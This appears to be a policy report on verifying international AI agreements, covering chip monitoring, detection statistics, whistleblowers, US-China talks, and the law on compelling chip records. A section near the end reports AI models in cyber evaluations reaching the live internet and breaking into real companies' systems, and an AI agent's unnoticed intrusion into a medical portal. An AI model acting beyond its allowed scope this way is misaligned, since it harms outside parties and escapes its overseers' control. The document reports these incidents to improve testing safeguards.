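*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, draws on 18 expert interviews and proposes six largely independent layers of checks. One layer consists of security features built into the chips, and two more use separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three depend on people and include whistleblower programmes, so that a state that defeated the electronics would still have to keep its staff quiet. The researchers warn that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Ben Harack and colleagues published the same year for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, found that states could verify some agreements without speculative advances in technology if they concentrated on large data centres.

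All these groups want several kinds of evidence, and all think that strong assurance would require a state to accept outsiders or their devices in its data centres. They differ mainly on what to rely on first. Wasil and colleagues start with methods that need no permission, Scher and Thiergart with the chip supply chain, and Baker and colleagues with devices and staff at known sites. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies would be, because the field is small. Miles Brundage worked on both the Baker and the Oxford Martin reports, Aaron Scher also contributed to the Oxford one, and Wasil and colleagues credit Baker with suggesting staff interviews.

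A strict limit on training runs requires far more checking than a duty to announce large ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, with approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. No one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. At 40 percent utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the ban's threshold, so clusters below the limit pose little risk. But 16 H100s fit into two servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025, so even a university with three such servers would have to move them to a monitored facility. The researchers accept that their plan would give up the US lead in AI and might leak secrets. They think the risk of human extinction justifies this,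 but governments that consider the risk small are unlikely to agree to so many inspections.

### Combining weak signals

Inspectors looking for an undeclared site have no list to sample from, so they depend on several weak signals. Suppose that in one year satellite images would reveal a particular hidden site with a probability of 0.3, customs data also with 0.3, and an insider with 0.2. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. If the three channels are independent, the chance that all of them miss the site is:

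0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.392

The chance that at least one finds it is therefore about 61 percent, twice as high as for the best single channel.

The channels are unlikely to be fully independent, because a careful state will try to defeat all of them. Suppose that half of all hidden sites are so well concealed that no channel can find them, and that the three channels have chances of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 of finding each of the other sites. Each channel still finds the same share of sites on average as before, but the chance that at least one channel finds a given site is now only 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 45 percent. A channel that fails for different reasons from the others may therefore add more than one with a slightly higher chance of detection. For example, a third satellite adds little if the site is under a mountain, but an electrician who worked there could still report it.

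False alarms cause a different problem. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 large sites are breaking the rules, and that a signal such as unusual power use flags half of the violators and 2 percent of the honest sites. Inspectors would then have a list of 10 violators and about 20 honest sites.

| | Violators | Honest sites |
|---|---|---|
| All sites | 20 | 980 |
| Flagged by one signal | 10 | about 20 |
| Flagged by both of two independent signals | 5 | about 0.4 |

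Of about 30 flagged sites, only 10 are violators. The signal wrongly flags only one honest site in 50, but honest sites are so much more common that they account for most of the flags. A government that treated each flag as proof would accuse two innocent operators for every guilty one. It should therefore inspect each flagged site and base any finding of a violation on that inspection.

If a flag required two signals, about 93 percent of flags would be correct, but 15 of the 20 violators would be missed. A treaty could sensibly use both standards. One signal would be enough for a written question or a routine visit, while two would justify a challenge inspection. Even then, 30 visits would be far more than the 18 a year under New START, and about 20 of them would open compliant data centres to foreign inspectors.

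### Insiders under a treaty

Almost every list of verification methods includes whistleblowers. But the reward programmes and protections in US law would do little for an engineer in a state that is hiding a training run, because the police who should protect the engineer work for that state.

A treaty could start by requiring each government to pass a law that lets its citizens report suspected violations to the treaty's own inspectors and forbids anyone to punish them for it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat proposed such a clause for nuclear disarmament. It gives witnesses a legal defence, but a state that breaks the treaty's main promise may also break its promise to protect them.

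Wasil and colleagues point out that the state might also physically or digitally keep employees from contacting anyone, and suggest regular in-person interviews so that employees don't have to initiate contact. If inspectors choose people at random and speak to each for the same length of time, being interviewed doesn't make anyone a suspect. For example, if 30 of a site's 600 employees know about a forbidden run and inspectors interview 60, they have about a 96 percent chance of meeting at least one person who knows. If each person who knows has only a 5 percent chance of telling the truth when interviewed, the chance that at least one does is about 14 percent. On average, only three of the people interviewed would know about the run, so if inspectors went straight to the right room the next day, the state would have a short list of suspects.

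People might be more willing to talk if they were interviewed in a neutral country such as Switzerland. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private and to take them and their families out of the country. Inspectors managed only a few private interviews inside Iraq and none abroad, and many scientists insisted on a witness or a tape recorder. Such reluctance is poor evidence of a violation. Some of the scientists may have been afraid, but others may have had nothing to reveal, since Iraq turned out to have no active weapons programmes.

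Anyone who reveals a violation may need asylum, along with close relatives who could otherwise become hostages. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in 1995, and Iraq then handed over a large collection of documents about the programmes. Kamel went home the next year after promises of a pardon and was killed within days. An offer of asylum also gives people a reason to invent a violation, so inspectors should confirm a story before anyone acts on it, though they may have to move the witness to safety before they can confirm it.

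Critics of rewards for whistleblowers object that a government which pays foreign citizens for secrets is inviting them to betray their country. This is a fair description of an American agency paying Chinese engineers under American law. It applies less well to a treaty that both countries have signed, because a Chinese engineer who reports a violation is helping to enforce a promise that China made. Even under a treaty, though, a large reward may tempt people to hand over unrelated secrets, and the host country could call every honest witness a paid spy. It would be better for the treaty body to pay from a common fund, with the same terms for Americans and Chinese. The fund could replace lost income and cover resettlement without offering large rewards. This might reduce the number of reports but would make the remaining ones easier to defend.

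### Where the US-China talks stand

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) describes the plans as voluntary confidence-building, since they include no means of verification or enforcement.

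On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week, and Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

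TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither the United States nor China has explained how it would monitor that promise. Inspections of data centres wouldn't help much. Inspectors can't tell from a count of chips whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation, and no army will let a rival watch its command posts during a war.

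The incident channel is more practical, but each government first has to learn of incidents at home. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says both countries would need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. He suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. OpenAI's break-in at Australia's Medicare portal was this kind of incident. If the portal had been Chinese, Washington could not have warned Beijing for most of the first 54 days, because OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed the break-in.

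Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, argue that AI companies in the US and China currently don't give their governments the information that an AI safety channel between the two countries needs. No US federal law specifically requires companies to report safety incidents, and the main federal centre for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's. Chinese officials have more legal power, and can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI to the public, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. But Lee and Hedlin note that several Chinese ministries and agencies share the work, and none specialises in AI safety.

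Inspections are much further away. At a panel discussion reported by VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that September's modest results might already be close to as much as the US-China relationship allows. New US chip controls, which BIS issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting, have further strained relations. Analysts told CNA for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Beijing was prepared to respond in kind.

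Researchers can do some of the preparation before there is a treaty. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, calls for research on verification tools that both countries can trust. Wasil and colleagues suggest exercises in which one team plans how to hide a training run and another works out how to find it. Teams from both countries could try this at a small data centre with nothing secret in it, to test whether their reading devices, seals and re-runs work before either government has to rely on them.

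## What the law lets each party demand or disclose

No treaty lets American and Chinese inspectors into each other's data centres, so national law decides who must, may or must not disclose information about AI chips. The rules depend on the record, the country and who is asking. For example, an American cloud provider can usually tell Nvidia how many chips a customer rents, but it may break the law if it volunteers the same number to BIS.

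### Compelling records and entry in the United States

BIS's powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act's enforcement section, *§ 4820. Enforcement* in the U.S. Code, lets officials require records from anyone subject to the export rules, search and seize controlled goods, and check buyers before and after a shipment. BIS can also run an undercover company on a commercial basis, so it could set up a shell reseller to identify smugglers who try to buy from it.

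Suppose BIS wants a Texas server maker's records on 200 machines sold to a Malaysian distributor. Under BIS's *§ 762.7 Producing and inspecting records*, officials first ask the company for the records. If it doesn't cooperate, they can issue a subpoena, an order to produce documents or testify. If the company ignores the subpoena, the Commerce Department can ask a federal court to enforce it, and the judge can punish further refusal as contempt. An employee who claims the privilege against self-incrimination must still answer, but prosecutors can't use the answer against her.

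Foreign companies required to keep records under the export rules must also produce them on request, but the regulation mentions no subpoena or court for these companies. If the Malaysian distributor doesn't reply, BIS's main leverage is the threat to cut off its supplies.

US officials can obtain a document more easily than they can enter a building. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. Officials need a warrant from a judge except in a few situations, such as at the border, where they can open a crate of servers without one.

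Another exception covers "closely regulated" industries, and the case closest to chip inspections is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987). In 1982 five police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn without a warrant, copied the identification numbers of several vehicles and parts, and found on a police computer that some were stolen. An inspector looking for diverted chips would do much the same with serial numbers. The Court upheld the search because New York had a substantial interest in stopping car theft and its rules for junkyards could not work without inspections. The statute was also an adequate substitute for a warrant, because it gave owners notice of inspections and limited when, where and what officers could search.

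Records about customers have more protection, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) shows. Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, car, dates of stay and means of payment, and to show the register to any police officer on demand. A hotel operator who refused could go to jail for six months. The Court voted five to four to strike down the duty to show the register on demand, because operators could not have a neutral person review the demand before they faced punishment. Nobody had challenged the duty to keep the register, and the Court left it in place.

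A cloud company's know-your-customer (KYC) file contains much the same facts as a hotel register. Under the reasoning in *Patel*, Congress could require cloud companies to record who rents large numbers of chips, and a BIS officer could subpoena the list as long as the company had a chance to object before handing it over. An agency can issue such a subpoena itself, without evidence of a violation. The city argued in *Patel* that a chance to object would give hotels time to falsify their registers. The Court replied that officers can guard the records until a hearing, or get a warrant for a surprise visit without telling the business.

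BIS could avoid most of this if the chip trade counted as closely regulated. But when the Supreme Court decided *Patel*, it had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Officials could argue that exporting advanced chips resembles dealing in firearms, because both require licences and diverted items can endanger the public. That argument is weak for a data centre in Virginia that never exports anything. In *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, Little reads *Patel* as narrowing the exception. The Court warned that almost any business would qualify if ordinary licences and sanitary rules were enough, citing a brief from Google.

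A law on chip inspections would be safest if it announced regular visits, listed what inspectors may examine, and had them pick sites at random from a registry. Random selection would address part of the reason Los Angeles lost its case over hotel inspections, since nothing limited which hotels officers could choose.

### The European Commission's powers

Under *Article 91* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model for the technical documentation that the developer must keep, and for any further information it needs to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. The documentation includes the computation used to train the model, the training time and the energy consumed. The Commission can therefore get the amount of computation directly from the developer, while a cloud provider can only estimate it from a bill. But Article 91 applies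 only to developers, so the Commission can't use it to request the cloud provider's bill and check the developer's figure.

*Article 92* lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient or the Commission suspects a systemic risk. The Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. It can then demand access to the model through a programming interface, or access to its source code.

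Neither article lets officials enter a building. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, which describes the Act before its recent amendments, notes that EU laws on digital markets and online services gave the Commission direct powers of interview and inspection that the AI Act mostly lacked. Amendments in force since July 2026 partly fill this gap. The new article, which ai-act-law.eu publishes as *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, lets officials enter a company's premises in the EU, but not a server hall in Texas, and examine its books and data. This power covers only the AI systems (products built on models) that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that also made the underlying model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists several exceptions, including systems for law enforcement and border control.

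The Commission's enforcement powers over model developers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission sent its first formal requests for information later that month. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which can't be right because the press reported the requests on 26 August.

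According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the European Commission required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia. None of the published accounts mentions a question about how many chips a developer has or where they are.

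There is some doubt about how binding the requests were. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for AI systems, nobody has to answer a simple request, although a misleading answer can lead to a fine. But these requests went to model developers, and Article 91 says that the developer "shall supply the information requested", without distinguishing simple requests from formal ones. Euractiv also describes a legal duty to answer, but adds that the Commission would send a second request before fining anyone for not replying. The better reading is that developers had to reply, but that missing one deadline would have had little consequence.

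Mondaq puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission nevertheless calls informal technical dialogues with developers "a first tool of choice". Limited staff may be one reason, since fewer than a third of employees at the Commission's AI Office work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

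### What a cloud provider may volunteer

In *Patel* the constitutional right belonged to the hotels, not their guests. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that bank customers have no constitutional claim to the bank's records about them. It later made an exception for long-term records of a phone's location, but a cloud customer is still mostly in the same position as a bank customer and has to rely on statutes and contracts.

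The most important American statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which covers companies that offer messaging, storage or computer processing to the public. It distinguishes the content of communications from records about the account. The training data, code and model files that a customer uploads to rented servers probably count as content. The customer's name, payment details, the types of chip rented and the hours of use are account records.

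| Record | Given voluntarily to another company | Given voluntarily to BIS | How BIS can compel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Only under exceptions such as consent | Only under exceptions such as consent or an emergency | Normally a warrant |
| Name, address, means of payment, length and type of service | Allowed | Only under exceptions such as consent or an emergency | Subpoena |
| Other account records, such as detailed power and network data | Allowed | Only under exceptions such as consent or an emergency | Court order or warrant in a criminal investigation |

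An emergency here means a danger of death or serious injury, so a suspicious training run would rarely qualify. A provider can also disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property. It isn't settled whether total chip-hours count as information about the type and length of service, which BIS can get by subpoena, or as part of the more detailed records.

Under the statute, an American provider that notices a customer's shell companies are all running parts of one job may warn the server maker but generally can't volunteer the customer's account records to BIS. The restriction covers only disclosure to American federal, state and local agencies, so the provider could legally send the same records to Malaysia's trade ministry. Congress wrote the law to keep the police from getting records informally, which is still a good reason for it. A provider can mostly avoid the restriction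 by adding a contract clause in which customers agree to disclosure to export authorities.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about living people and mostly doesn't cover information about companies. A provider in Frankfurt can therefore report that a certain company rents 800 H100s without disclosing personal data. The names and passport copies of the company's directors are personal data, so the provider needs a legal ground to pass them on. A duty under EU law or an EU member state's law is one such ground, but a duty under American law isn't. Under Article 48, a foreign agency's order has no force by itself unless an international agreement supports it.

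The Frankfurt provider may still be able to rely on its legitimate interest in keeping its supply of chips, if it sends no more data than necessary and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. It must also follow the GDPR's rules on sending data abroad. It can often avoid these questions by naming only the customer's parent company and the country where the parent is headquartered.

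A contract can forbid disclosures that statutes allow. A typical cloud contract requires the provider to keep the customer's business confidential, except for disclosures that the law requires. That exception covers a subpoena but may not cover a questionnaire from a server maker, which has commercial power over the provider but no legal authority. A provider that answers the questionnaire could therefore owe its customer damages, so new contracts should say which suppliers and agencies may receive ownership and usage records.

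### Business secrets after disclosure

Companies are more willing to disclose secrets if the recipient can't pass them on. The main American case on this is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency their test data before they could sell a product. Monsanto objected that the agency could publish the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, so the government may have to pay for destroying its value.

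The outcome depended on what the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company had marked as a trade secret, so Monsanto could claim compensation if the agency broke that guarantee. It had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the statute in 1978, because by then it knew how the agency might use them. The Court also refused to block disclosure in advance, since Monsanto could sue for money afterwards, but money would not make a chip company's design secret again once it was public.

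By this test, secrets that companies give to BIS have good but incomplete protection. The U.S. Code bars BIS from releasing licence applications, company reports and investigation evidence to the public unless the Commerce Secretary determines that release is in the national interest. A company that files a report today knows about that exception, so it would probably have a weak claim to compensation if the Secretary used it. Congressional committees responsible for the subject can also demand the information, but they may not publish what a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that secrecy is contrary to the national interest.

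Article 78 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, and must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

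An article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that these terms favour companies, because regulators have to show strict necessity, which the Act doesn't define, while a company can often obstruct access just by claiming secrecy. This is a serious concern for people outside government who want to see a regulator's findings. It is less convincing for the Commission's own requests, because Article 91 doesn't give companies a right to withhold an answer on grounds of secrecy. A developer's lawyers can still delay the answer by arguing about what is strictly necessary.

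A private auditor's duties come mainly from its contract and from trade-secret law, which has an exception for whistleblowers who report to officials in confidence. Whatever the contract says, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can subpoena any person in an export investigation, including an auditor who has records of a developer's chip inventory. An auditor can promise to tell the developer about a subpoena where the law allows, and to keep no copies it doesn't need, but it can't honestly promise that BIS will never see its notes.

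### Requests in Malaysia

US law lets BIS investigate abroad only "consistent with applicable law", and BIS officers need the host government's consent to visit a buyer there. An American court can order a company in the United States to produce records from a foreign branch it controls, but the court has little power over a reseller with no American assets.

A cooperative host may have weak powers of its own. According to a summary in The Rakyat Post, which quotes no official, the Malaysian government admitted that it had no specific law against re-exporting chips. But in July 2025 its trade ministry had already announced that exporters needed a permit to send high-performance American AI chips out of the country, under a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act of 2010. The clause covers unlisted goods if the exporter knows or suspects that somebody will misuse them.

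Malaysia had a general law, but prosecutors would have to prove what the exporter knew or suspected. The rack that Gigabyte traced from Shanghai reached its Malaysian customer in late 2025, months after the ministry's announcement. Anyone who then sent it to China without a permit may have broken both Malaysian and American law.

Malaysia directed data centres to follow BIS's new rule, which was quicker than passing a law, but it isn't clear what penalty a data centre would face for ignoring the direction. The direction also appears not to cover Nvidia's A100, even though US rules bar that chip from China. The deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that the direction applied to chips of "five nanometres and below", and TSMC makes the A100 with an older 7-nanometre process.

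The trade minister asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its know-your-customer (KYC) records, but does not seem to have ordered it to. The Stored Communications Act would probably not stop Nvidia from agreeing, because it covers cloud providers' account records rather than chip sellers' sales records, but confidentiality terms and privacy laws might. Nvidia could require future buyers to consent to such sharing, though this would not help with buyers whose chips have already disappeared.

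### Chinese secrecy and blocking laws

Some governments forbid companies to answer foreign requests. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Fines can reach 1 million yuan (about $140,000), or 5 million yuan if the consequences are serious. BIS very probably counts as a law enforcement body, since its agents can carry firearms and make arrests. A private auditor is not a law enforcement body, so the ban doesn't directly cover giving it data. But if a company in China knows that the auditor will pass its records to BIS, Chinese officials could treat the auditor as a go-between.

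The counter-espionage law is vaguer and more dangerous. It bans illegally providing documents or data "related to national security and interests", a phrase it doesn't define, even if the foreigner who wants them has no link to a spy agency. A shopping website's ownership records are unlikely to qualify, but those of a data centre that serves the army might. An employee therefore can't be sure whether answering an auditor would break the law.

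China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 can restrict how companies act on such information. It forbids anyone to carry out, or help carry out, another country's discriminatory measures against Chinese people or organisations, and lets the victims sue in Chinese courts. In May 2025 China's commerce ministry warned that companies might break this law if they helped enforce American guidance against using Huawei's Ascend chips. A cloud company that drops a customer to satisfy BIS could face the same accusation. How much this matters depends on whether the company has staff or property in China.

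Auditors also have reason to worry about being punished for investigating in China. In March 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for investors and other clients, and detained five Chinese employees. That summer Beijing's statistics bureau penalised the firm about 10.7 million yuan ($1.5 million) for 37 "foreign-related" surveys conducted without approval. China released the five employees in March 2025.

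The published penalty was imposed under rules about statistics, so the case is poor evidence of how Chinese courts would apply the data or espionage laws to a chip audit. It shows that the authorities can act against ordinary due diligence without relying on either law. They detained local staff, and an auditor would also rely on local staff for most of its work in China.

### A Singapore cloud company with a Chinese customer

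Suppose a Singapore cloud company orders 20 servers from an American supplier. The cloud company's largest customer, the Singapore subsidiary of a Hangzhou software company, rents 800 H100s from it. Together, these chips have a total processing performance (TPP) just above the 12 million threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule. The rule requires sellers to look into a data centre's customers, so the supplier asks for ownership records on all of them.

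| Record | Where it is | Main obstacle | What the cloud company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's directors and direct shareholders | Singapore's public company register | None | Send an extract |
| The people who ultimately control the customer | The customer's files and a register closed to the public | Singapore's privacy law and the cloud contract | Ask for consent, or give only the parent's name and country |
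| The number of chips rented | The cloud company's billing system | The cloud contract | Ask for consent to give the total TPP |
| The parent's internal list of owners | Hangzhou | Chinese data and espionage laws | Use published company filings instead |

The supplier needs much less information than it asked for. Once it knows that the ultimate parent has its headquarters in Hangzhou and that the rental exceeds 12 million TPP, it needs a licence, regardless of what a director's passport shows. The cloud company should send those two facts and not ask anyone in Hangzhou to email internal files. It should also assume that BIS will see whatever it sends, because BIS can subpoena the supplier.

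The conflict is now more commercial than legal. The cloud company may lose the servers if it answers honestly, because BIS presumes it will refuse most licences involving China, according to A&O Shearman. Cutting the rental to 750 H100s would reduce it to 11.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold if the company has no other Chinese customers, but servers for Singapore would still need an ordinary licence. Ending the rental might lead to a lawsuit in China. Lying would be worse, because a false answer to an American company can also be a crime in Singapore, which charged three men with fraud in 2025 for allegedly deceiving suppliers about where servers would end up.

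The harder case is a customer whose parent is a shell company in the British Virgin Islands and who says Chinese law forbids naming the owners. Neither the cloud company nor its supplier can easily check whether this is true. The November rule treats the missing information as a red flag either way. That is harsh on a customer who really is bound by a secrecy law, but if suppliers accepted the explanation, any front company could give it.

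## How the channels themselves create security risks

Every channel that gives outsiders information about chips also creates another copy of that information or gives another person access to it. An auditor who counts a developer's chips could sell the count to a competitor, and a database that helps officials find diverted servers would also help a spy find data centres. Safeguards exist for these risks, but most also hide some information from the people doing the checking.

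### People with access

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on its AI supercomputers. From May 2022 to May 2023, he copied confidential files to his personal account on Google's cloud service. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports a figure of more than 500 files from the trial, while NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* cites a 2025 indictment that put it above 1,000. While still at Google, Ding discussed a senior job with one Chinese start-up and founded another. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither, and that an intern scanned his badge at the office while he was in China.

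Google had the evidence long before it noticed the theft. According to the original indictment, it searched Ding's network history only at the end of December 2023, 19 months after the first upload. It did so after learning that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of another company.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes that verdict, but it is out of date because the trial judge threw out the espionage convictions in August. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that he found the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese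 government would benefit. The theft convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The case is therefore evidence of theft by someone with access, but not of recruitment by a state.

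Ding was an employee, but an embedded evaluator with the same access could copy files in the same way. A background check before he was hired would have helped only if he was already planning the theft. Companies can do more by limiting how many files one person can open, having someone review large transfers within days, and regularly asking staff about outside jobs. Anthropic has taken the first step for its most valuable files. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company cut the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to systems that hold its models' learned parameters.

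Personal ties can also give someone access. Jensen Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed, has raised the question of whether an intelligence service could have learned anything through it, but that suspicion is unproven. Requiring disclosure of such relationships to the board would be a sensible safeguard either way.

### One contractor, four AI developers

Irregular, a security company in Tel Aviv, builds simulated computer networks in which AI developers test how well their models can hack. From April 2026, some models in these tests had unintended access to the internet and got into the systems of real companies. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz). Google confirmed that its Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems in May during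 Irregular's tests. Anthropic and OpenAI reported similar incidents.

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the contractor Irregular accepts that it left internet access on by mistake. But Irregular didn't control every safeguard. The fullest account of who did what is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which covers only Anthropic's own tests.

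| Safeguard | Who was responsible | What went wrong | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the test network offline | Irregular | Internet access was on | No internet by default, with a check before every evaluation |
| Choosing invented company names | Irregular | One matched a real website | Irregular plans to recheck names before each run |
| Telling the model its limits | Anthropic | The instructions said there was no internet but set no limits on where to look | Instructions must state what the model may and may not touch |
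| Checking that the network matched the instructions | Both | Neither noticed the mismatch | The two sides plan to document each set-up together |
| Watching the tests | Both | Neither had adequate live monitoring | A monitor must stop any run that leaves the agreed scope |

Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the new rules on isolation, instructions and monitoring. The rules make tests safer but can make them less informative. Irregular argues that tests without internet access are less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. A tester might then underestimate what a model can do.

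In July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 stored test runs and found the incidents in six of them, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six. The earliest incident had gone unnoticed for roughly three months, according to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress. Anthropic could not have found that incident if it had deleted its records after 30 days.

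Other developers depended on the contractor, Irregular, to tell them about the incidents. Anthropic informed Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later, according to OpenAI (2026). Irregular also told Meta and Google. The public learned in stages, from Anthropic's announcement on 30 July to Google's confirmation in mid-September (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Google said it did not need to disclose the incidents because Gemini's safety mechanisms had stopped the model, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. Google's head of security engineering says in Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* that Google made sure the three companies knew, and that it worked with Irregular on changes to Irregular's processes.

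It is still unclear how many incidents there were. In early August, Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Its later account traces the problem to a single test scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of three different scenarios. Security experts told The Record that Irregular had left key questions unanswered (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*). Irregular said it had waited for its customers to finish their own disclosures.

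Auditors will face this problem too. Few outsiders can examine the leading developers, so one auditing firm's mistake can affect several of them. The firm's duty of confidentiality to each client also limits what it can tell the others. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes letting clients learn, months later, whether a newly discovered fault affected their tests. The tester would need to record how it configured each run. It could then warn every affected client without identifying the others.

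Government testers have also made mistakes. In a July test, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access but didn't clearly explain how they could use it, and some acted against real systems. According to OpenAI's account, the institute noticed three days after the test began, because its security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and contained the activity within about an hour. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reviewing how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

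In October NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out voluntary steps for American companies, including telling affected parties and the government about incidents. Australian guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends credentials that expire quickly and warns against relying only on instructions to the model.

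### China and the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the risks of alleged "backdoors", or hidden ways into a device, in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and claimed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It published no technical evidence. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips also had no kill switches or spyware, and that adding such features would help hackers.

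The regulator may partly have wanted to steer buyers towards Chinese chips, since the United States had just agreed to let H20 sales resume. But a foreign customer can reasonably fear a function it can't see. Whether that fear is justified depends largely on how the reporting function works.

Suppose a data centre in Kuala Lumpur installs a program that sends the manufacturer each chip's identifier once a day. The operator can read the program's source code, build its own copy and examine every message before it leaves the building. The chip can sign the message to prove where it came from without hiding its contents from the operator. The program doesn't need to accept commands. Checking a chip's location by signal delay does require an incoming message, but that message can be just a random number for the chip to sign.

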